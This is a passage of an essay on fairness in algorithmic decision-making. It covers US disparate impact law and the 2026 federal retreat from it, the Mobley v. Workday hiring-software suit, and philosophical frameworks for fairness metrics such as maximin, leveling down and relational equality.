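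### Ricci v. DeStefano

The strongest argument against disparate impact begins with a dispute over promotions in the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. In 2003, 25 of 43 white candidates passed the city's exam for lieutenant, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results of its promotion exams, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. The Court held that the city had made a decision because of race, which it could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate impact case, and that the low ratio alone did not meet this standard.

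The Court did not decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the "war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cited his remark when the present administration took up the question.

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 set the goal of ending disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order's objection, according to the Justice Department, is that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. This is wrong about the statute, because an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that its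 test is job-related, but it has more merit as a description of what rebutting the presumption costs.

### The case against: employers will watch the numbers

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to federal agencies, makes the full argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a memo of June 9, 2026. The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. An employer who may have to defend every gap will keep track of race, and will be tempted to change a test or a decision because too many people of one race passed. Anyone who loses a job as a result has lost it because of race. The government may not discriminate in this way itself, so in the office's view it may not push employers to do so either.

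According to the memo, the 1978 guidelines also make an honest defense expensive. An employer whose procedure has adverse impact is expected to validate it, and the guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one type of validation study, 25 for another and 19 for a third. A small company might find it cheaper to adjust its hiring until the ratio is above 0.8.

To remove that pressure, the Office of Legal Counsel would require employers to have only a rational business purpose for a practice, and would presume that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job-related. Claimants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an alternative with less impact was equally effective, including in cost. Disparate impact claims would then serve only to "smoke out" employers who probably discriminated on purpose.

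### The case for: the requirement may be useless

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, gives the best argument for the other side. She says the legal question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. In her account, the law has led employers to replace arbitrary height limits and unnecessary degree requirements with tests of relevant skills, which helps both employers and qualified people of every race. Burrows denies that the law makes employers favor anyone, because it protects everyone equally and forbids only gaps that the employer can't justify.

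Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes a rebuttal of the memo that Burrows and other former EEOC leaders published on July 1. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, words that don't mention motive. They say the Court's majority in Ricci resolved the conflict between the two parts of the statute, and that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion. They also complain that the memo offers no evidence that employers are making decisions by race.

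That complaint is fair, though the former leaders don't seem to have measured it either. It happened at least once, in Ricci, but that case fits the memo's argument better than most disparate impact claims do. New Haven discarded an exam because of who had passed it. An employer might instead notice a low ratio, check its diploma requirement, find that people without diplomas do the job just as well, and drop it. This employer checked the requirement because of race but dropped it because it was useless, and every applicant now faces the same rule. Under the memo's argument, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That would cover New Haven, but it is hard to see why it should cover this employer.

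The memo's position is also hard to reconcile with Griggs, which it claims to follow. Duke Power required a high school education and an aptitude test, and the memo lists both among the practices to presume job-related. The memo responds that the company probably did intend to discriminate, since it had segregated jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may well be true, but the Court in Griggs accepted the finding of no intent and still ruled against the company.

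### What a gap is evidence of

Neither side defends demographic parity. The memo allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and Burrows accepts a gap of any size if the test is job-related and no less discriminatory alternative exists. They disagree about whether a gap is evidence of a hidden motive, as in the memo, or of an unnecessary barrier, as Burrows holds. They also disagree about how good an employer's justification has to be. In terms of the equation, almost any plausible J would be enough under the memo, while Burrows wants proof that J predicts performance.

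Both sides can say they want equal treatment. The memo quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the Constitution "guarantees equal laws, not equal results", and Burrows can reply that a diploma requirement unrelated to the job doesn't treat equally capable people equally. Appealing to equality therefore can't settle the dispute, and people have to decide whether it is worse for an employer to consider race when choosing its tests or for capable people to lose jobs because of tests that don't show who can do the work.

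The choice matters a great deal for hiring software because a model has no motives, and the employer that buys it may not know why it rejects people. If disparate impact is only evidence of bad intent, most claims about such tools will fail. The memo leaves applicants one way to make a claim, because an employer that knowingly refuses an equally good model with a smaller gap between groups looks suspicious. But rejected applicants would have to find and test that model themselves, usually without access to the one that rejected them.

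### What the memo changed

The memo did not change Title VII and does not bind courts. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, says it binds only the EEOC. Workers can still sue employers. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that state-law claims survive too.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally. An employer that stops checking its tests because of the memo could still lose a disparate impact case in a state court, or in a federal court that follows Griggs.

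Federal enforcement, however, has changed a great deal. The EEOC dropped disparate impact cases after the executive order, and on June 30, 2026 it withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines.

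The EEOC may also stop collecting data on the race and sex of workers, which companies with at least 100 employees have had to report each year since 1966. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending this requirement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. The only Democratic commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said the change would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The reports count employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates. But the agency has used them to decide which employers to investigate, and without them it would depend more on complaints from people who seldom know how others fared.

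### Mobley v. Workday

A major private lawsuit is testing these questions for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. The judge, Rita Lin, has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves.

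On June 22, 2026, Lin let most of the case continue. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that she refused to dismiss claims under California law, although Workday had argued that the law did not protect applicants in other states. She also kept a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain. The rulings do not decide whether the software discriminates.

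Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". If true, that would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination but a weaker one to a disparate impact claim, since pymetrics' models didn't use race either. The federal memo may also matter less to Mobley's case than it first appears, because it expressly leaves aside age discrimination, which is central to the case.

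Workday's software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period the lawsuit covers, according to court filings. To measure any disparity, the parties will have to choose whether to pool those applications or compare applicants for each job. The pymetrics data show that a vendor can pass one comparison and fail the other.

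## Proposals for stating what people are owed

Petersen and Novick wanted employers to write down how much they valued each possible result of a hiring test. Baumann and colleagues want anyone who uses a fairness metric to make a similar statement, but about what a decision is worth to the people it affects. Their equation for group metrics is part of a larger framework for making such statements, and the framework can also produce new metrics.

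### Four questions

Users of the framework must specify what each decision is worth to the person who gets it (Q in the equation), which groups to compare, who has an equal claim (J), and which pattern the benefits should follow. Baumann and colleagues want groups compared only if membership has at least a weak causal link to the prediction or outcome, so that auditors don't waste time on gaps between arbitrary groups, such as people with odd and even house numbers. The usual group metrics all use equality as the pattern.

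Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, assigns illustrative values to the four possible results of a loan application. A loan is worth 10 to someone who repays it and −5 to someone who defaults. A rejection is worth −1 to someone who would have repaid and 0 to someone who would have defaulted. In practice, he proposes that experts and the people affected agree on the values.

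Two standard metrics follow from simpler choices. Suppose approval is worth a to everyone and rejection is worth b. In a group with approval rate r, the average person gets:

b + (a − b) × r

If a and b have different values, and each is the same for both groups, the group averages are equal exactly when the approval rates are equal, as demographic parity requires.

Under equal opportunity, only people who would repay have a claim. With Baumann's values, the average value for a group's repayers is −1 + 11 × (the share of them approved), so the averages of two groups are again equal exactly when these shares are equal. The bank in the lending example approves 80% of repayers in each group, so both averages are 7.8.

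Both derivations assume that a decision is worth the same in each group. Baumann gives a wrongful rejection a value of only −1 because he expects another bank to approve the loan. If repayers in group B have nowhere else to borrow and a wrongful rejection is worth −4 to them, their average falls to 7.2 (−4 + 14 × 0.8). The bank would then satisfy equal opportunity even though its decisions were worth less to repayers in group B.

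### Three models for one bank

The pattern matters as much as the values. Suppose the bank can choose between its current model, a retrained one that fits group B better and group A worse, and a third that differs from the current one only by rejecting 24 more repayers in group A. All three approve 8 of the 40 defaulters in group A and 14 of the 70 in group B. This time everyone, including defaulters, has an equal claim.

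| | Current | Retrained | Leveled down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repayers approved, group A | 48 of 60 | 42 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Repayers approved, group B | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average value, group A | 4.28 | 3.62 | 1.64 |
| Average value, group B | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.64 |

Baumann and colleagues describe four patterns. Equality minimizes the gap between the two groups' averages. Maximin, which they trace to John Rawls, makes the worse-off group's average as high as possible. Priority adds the two averages after multiplying the worse-off group's by a weight greater than 1. Sufficiency requires every group's average to reach a minimum.

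| Pattern | Current | Retrained | Leveled down | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equality (gap) | 2.64 | 1.65 | 0 | Leveled down |
| Maximin (lower average) | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.64 | Retrained |
| Priority, weight 1.5 | 6.74 | 6.58 | 4.10 | Current |
| Priority, weight 3 | 9.20 | 9.53 | 6.56 | Retrained |
| Sufficiency, minimum 1.8 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Retrained |

Each model comes out best under at least one pattern, although nobody has changed a single value or count. Under priority, the current and retrained models tie at a weight of exactly 2, so someone who chooses priority still has to say how much more the worse-off group should count. (The formula also adds group averages, so a group of 100 people counts as much as a group of 10,000.)

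Equality and maximin rank the retrained and leveled-down models differently. With two groups, a model with a higher minimum group average and a bigger gap must also have a higher maximum group average. So whenever maximin ranks one model higher and equality ranks the other higher, the model ranked higher by equality is a case of leveling down.

The choice of who has a claim can cancel the effect of the values. In Baumann's lending example, the applicants' representatives decide that only repayers have a claim, and they choose maximin. The −5 for a default then drops out of the calculation, and the bank gets the best possible fairness score by lending to everybody. In the table's group B, that would give the average applicant −0.5, which is worse than the −0.3 from lending to nobody. Baumann weighs the fairness score against the bank's profits in a later step. That would prevent the bank from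 lending to everybody, but for the bank's sake, not the defaulters'. Users of the framework should therefore check that each value they argued over still affects the result.

### When equality makes both groups worse off

Nobody in group B gains from the leveled-down model, and 24 people in group A lose a loan they would have repaid. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. Baumann and colleagues give a medical example in which even the group that equality was supposed to help ends up worse off.

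A hospital has a new cancer drug that gives some patients severe side effects. Over the following year, a patient who takes the drug and has no side effects loses no healthy life, an untreated patient loses 0.4 years, and a patient with side effects loses 0.8. The drug therefore helps, on average, only patients with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital treats exactly those patients. Fewer minority patients qualify because the clinical trials did not represent them well.

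Suppose 60 of 100 majority patients and 30 of 100 minority patients have an 80% chance of avoiding side effects, and everyone else has a 30% chance. The hospital could reach demographic parity by treating 45 patients in each group.

| | Treated now | Years lost per patient | Treated under parity | Years lost per patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 60 | 0.256 | 45 | 0.292 |
| Minority | 30 | 0.328 | 45 | 0.352 |

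Fifteen majority patients would miss a drug that would probably have helped them, and 15 minority patients would take one that would probably harm them. Under maximin, the hospital would keep its current rule, because no other selection of patients would leave the minority better off.

That is the right answer about whom to treat with this drug, but minority patients could still complain that the trials neglected them. Maximin ranks only the available options, so it doesn't capture that complaint unless someone adds "run better trials" to the list. Baumann and colleagues accept that better data may be the right response to a gap, but note that such data can still reflect social inequalities.

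Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that leveling down is common because developers usually train a model to shrink a gap without specifying how. They proposed "leveling up" instead, by setting a minimum for every group, for example in its selection rate or in the share of qualified people whom the model identifies. The EU's Court of Justice went further in Milkova and Cresco, where the disadvantaged group temporarily got everything the favored group had.

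Choosing what to set a minimum for, and how high to set it, is again a moral choice. If the bank must approve at least 75% of repayers in each group, the current model passes and the retrained one fails, because it approves only 70% of repayers in group A. This reverses the result for sufficiency in the table, where only the retrained model reached the minimum. Both rules guarantee every group a minimum, but this one applies to the share of repayers approved, while the one in the table applies to the average value to all applicants.

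Wilms and Heitz proved that the best compromises between a decision-maker's own goals and a fairness score based on any of these patterns always use a threshold on each person's chance of success, and that the thresholds may differ between groups. Sometimes the threshold works in reverse, so that a lender approves the applicants who are less likely to repay and rejects the safest ones. This can happen when a group's average benefit has to come down, because the safest borrowers also gain the most from a loan. An auditor who saw only the resulting averages might not notice that the lender was rejecting its safest applicants.

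They also give an example in which a model applies different thresholds to each group without access to group membership, because other features reveal it. A company could therefore, in effect, adopt a separate standard for each sex without deciding to. That matters in the EU and the United States, where separate standards can be unlawful.

Wilms and Heitz present the set of best compromises as a benchmark for courts that ask whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. The set would be useful evidence because it covers every possible technique, not just the ones a company tried. But it depends on the values and the fairness score, so a court would have to settle those before it could say which alternatives were less discriminatory.

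### Are group averages the right place to look for justice?

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, three of the framework's four creators, later questioned part of it in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* They point out that theories of distributive justice usually concern how benefits should be shared among individuals, while group metrics compare group averages. Replacing "individual" with "group" and "benefit" with "average benefit" can turn a theory into something its supporters would reject.

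Sufficiency is their clearest case. Suppose people need 100 units of food to survive. In one group, 95 people have 101 units and five have none. In another, 95 people have 99 units and five have 200. The first group averages about 96 units and the second about 104, so only the second group passes a test of averages. But 95 people starve in the second group, compared with five in the first.

Maximin has a similar problem. The worst-off individuals may belong to a group that does well on average, and a rule that helps the group with the lowest average will then not help them. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that Rawls is a partial exception, because he illustrated his principle with the average expectations of social classes.

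They propose two tests. The first measures how far individuals are from the ideal distribution. Since no real system reaches the ideal, the second checks whether the departures from it fall more heavily on some groups. A teacher who grades everyone correctly except a small minority, whose members all deserve a B but get a C, might do fairly well on the first test but would fail the second. A bank that decides every loan by coin toss fails the first test but passes the second.

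This is an improvement for sufficiency, where the second test compares the share of each group that has enough. It also explains why group metrics look egalitarian even to people who don't believe in equal outcomes. Someone may think people need only enough and still object if most of those who don't have enough are from one ethnic group.

But using both tests requires more moral judgments than using one. A user has to choose the ideal, decide how failures should be distributed, and choose between a model that comes closer to the ideal and one that spreads its failures more evenly. The second test also allows leveling down. If 90% of one group and 70% of another have enough, a government could pass by bringing the first group down to 70%. Hertweck and colleagues suggest that requiring a minimum share in every group would avoid this, but they leave open whether any remaining gap between groups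 would be unjust.

### Metrics and complaints that don't demand equality

Some fairness metrics do not demand equality, contrary to the premise of Weerts and colleagues, and developers already use a version of maximin. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) trains models to make the highest group error as low as possible. If one model is wrong about 5% of one group and 12% of another, and a second is wrong about 8% and 11%, this method picks the second. It would never pick a third that was wrong about 12% of both, even though only the third has equal error rates.

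The premise also fails for a metric that Baumann and colleagues attribute to Muhammad Bilal Zafar and co-authors. It requires each group to prefer the decisions it gets to those it would get if the system treated its members as another group. Two groups can have very different approval rates and still meet this requirement, because each group's results are compared only with its own hypothetical results. A model that ignores group membership always meets it, as long as "prefer" allows for ties.

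Sen's question about what should be equal still applies, in a different form, to metrics that give up equality. To use a minimax metric, somebody has to say in what respect a group is worst off. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants were worse off by false positive rate and white defendants by false negative rate, so someone who wants to help the worst-off group has to choose a measure, just as ProPublica and Northpointe did. The emptiness claim therefore extends to every distributive pattern, since none settles anything until somebody says what it applies to and among whom.

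Complaints that involve no comparison are a harder test. Suppose a bank rejects Lena because it has confused her with a man who defaulted. The bank has wronged her even if it makes this mistake equally often in every group, and even if she is its only applicant. Her complaint is that the bank used false information about her, and she can make it without saying whom she should be equal to.

Lena's complaint avoids the claim that equality is empty because it doesn't appeal to equality. It fits Westen's view that people should state what they are entitled to and leave equality out. But most complaints about inaccuracy are more complicated. The bank's model rejects 20% of the people who would repay, and no model could get this to zero. Suppose the bank could cut it to 15% by reading every applicant's bank statements. Whether it owes applicants that reduction depends on how one weighs a fairer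 chance of a loan against privacy and cost, and an accuracy figure is not enough to decide this.

American lenders already have to give specific reasons to rejected applicants who ask for them. An applicant told that her income is too low has been given a reason, but she still doesn't know how much more she would need to earn, or whether the rule is a good one. How much explanation the lender owes her depends on what she needs it for, such as correcting a mistake, improving her chances or challenging the rule.

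People who demand accuracy or an explanation also need a moral account, but theirs must specify how much is owed and who should bear the burden of providing it, rather than what should be equal and between whom. These questions are often easier to answer for one person at a time, and asking them also identifies wrongs that every group metric would miss.

### Equal opportunity and equal standing

Other proposals try to state directly what should be equal. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity*, Heidari and colleagues (2019) start from the idea that it is fair for people's prospects to depend on their effort, but not on circumstances such as their sex or their parents' income. They ask whether the part of a person's benefit that her effort doesn't account for has the same distribution whatever her circumstances.

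The result depends on how one measures effort. Suppose students in group A study 20 hours a week on average, and students in group B, who more often have jobs, study 12. A student in group B who studies 16 hours has worked less than the average student in group A but more than most of her own group. One version of equal opportunity, which Heidari and colleagues link to Rawls, compares people who study the same number of hours. Another, based on the economist John Roemer's work, compares people whose hours rank the same within their own groups, on the ground that circumstances affect effort too. Heidari and colleagues interpret equalized odds as a case of the first version and predictive parity as a case of the second.

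This gives each metric a recognizable moral position, which most of its users don't provide. But it works only if the data contain something that can reasonably be called effort. Equalized odds has to treat the recorded outcome as effort, and whether someone repays a loan may depend more on whether she kept her job than on how hard she tried.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected to this approach in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a society in which people relate to one another as equals, a position philosophers call relational equality. She rejected the goal of correcting for luck in how goods are distributed, partly because officials would have to judge which people were to blame for their own misfortune.

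Relational equality helps explain why Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to scoring people at all. Welfare applicants had to accept being scored by an algorithm for signs of error and possibly being visited at home, while other residents who get money from the state may never face anything similar. Comparing welfare applicants with one another cannot reveal this difference in standing. Relational equality is less useful for choosing between two models when applicants are treated with respect under both, because one must then decide how large a gap in errors amounts to treating people as inferiors.

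In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green applies similar ideas to algorithms. He argues that researchers face an impossible choice between metrics because they study a single decision in isolation, an approach he calls formal algorithmic fairness. He proposes substantive algorithmic fairness, in which researchers consider the social hierarchies behind a gap between groups and the consequences of the decision. Reformers could then reduce the inequalities that make the groups differ, or change the decision so that it does less harm to the people it goes against.

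The COMPAS figures show what the second option can achieve. If a higher-risk label adds one month to a sentence instead of twelve, the difference in average added time between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend falls from 2.6 months to about a week. The error rates stay the same and the impossibility theorem still applies, but the unequal error rates have much less effect on sentences.

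Green's advice is good wherever an institution can lower the stakes. It's harder to follow when the good is scarce, because an employer with one vacancy has to reject all but one applicant. Green's method also needs a moral account, because anyone using it has to say which hierarchies are unjust and which harms an institution must reduce. He acknowledges that these are political questions.

Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the textbook that supplied several definitions of metrics, has become a sharp critic of relying on them. In a 2022 lecture, *The Limits of the Quantitative Approach to Discrimination*, he argued that quantitative methods, as researchers currently use them, mostly help justify the status quo. Researchers usually assume that there is no discrimination until the data prove otherwise, and they often depend on the institution under study for the data. They also tend to study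 one decision at a time and miss disadvantages that build up.

A hiring process can fail the four-fifths rule even when every stage passes it. Suppose a company screens résumés, then gives a test, then holds interviews, and at each stage one group's pass rate is 0.9 times the other's. Each stage meets the rule's minimum ratio of 0.8, but the group's overall chance of a job is about 0.73 times the other's.

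But that calculation is also quantitative, as was the pilot that revealed bias in Amsterdam's model. Narayanan's criticism is strongest against studies that treat one metric as a verdict on an institution. Historical research and interviews can show why women avoided a department or why a city investigates welfare applicants at all. That evidence alone can't settle which of these facts is unjust, so researchers who study institutions still have to say what people are owed.

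### Asking the people affected

It seems natural to ask the people affected by the decisions to make these choices. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) had 30 people without AI expertise assess a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. The model was trained on a standard German dataset with 20 features per applicant. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose which features the model should treat fairly, matched each with a metric, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept. They could then revise their priorities. Participants did not learn how the model would rate them, because earlier research had found that people think a system is fairer when it favors them.

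The researchers analyzed 26 of the participants, who produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric.

| Choice | Times chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A metric of their own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional demographic parity | 18 |
| Consistency (similar people get similar results) | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

The other two metrics offered received the remaining three choices. One of them was predictive parity, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. Most of the metrics that participants devised themselves combined existing ones, such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness.

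Participants also wanted to protect more attributes than the law does. Gender and being a foreign worker each got 21 votes and age got 20, but 15 people chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. One called the telephone question "just nonsense". This is closer to a complaint about irrelevance than a demand for equality between people with and without telephones, although the study's design treated it as a demand for equality.

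They set strict limits. The average for counterfactual fairness by age was 6%, compared with the 10% or 20% that experts often allow. But a percentage means different things for different metrics, and the exact figures may not be stable because ten of the 26 changed their priorities during the session.

The popularity of counterfactual fairness needs careful interpretation because participants saw a simplified version that changes one feature and keeps all the others the same, without the causal model that Kusner and colleagues require. A bank can pass this simplified test for gender just by deleting gender from the data, even if other features still put women at a disadvantage. Participants who said they wanted to remove the influence of irrelevant features may have been happy with this, or they may not have realized how little the test guarantees.

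The researchers also left out four participants who thought fairness meant judging whether applicants could afford the loan. One of them said a bank's main objective isn't only morality. Leaving them out made sense for a study of how people choose among outcome metrics, but a bank that treated the results as a vote would be ignoring the people who rejected the question. The sample was also small and unusual, since 19 of the 30 people were in their twenties and all but one had a university degree.

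Luo and colleagues suggest that developers could adopt the most popular pairs of features and metrics, but warn that this might not prevent unfairness if most people share a bias. Similarity functions learned from judges' answers have the same problem, and asking more people would not remove the bias.

People's answers have more authority on some of the framework's questions than on others. Applicants know better than a bank how much a default would hurt them, or whether they could borrow elsewhere, so their answers should carry great weight in setting the values of 10, −5 and −1. They have no such advantage in judging who has an equal claim, because that question is also about other people. The study's participants were asked about features, metrics and limits, but not about what they were best placed to answer, which is how much a loan or a rejection would matter to them.
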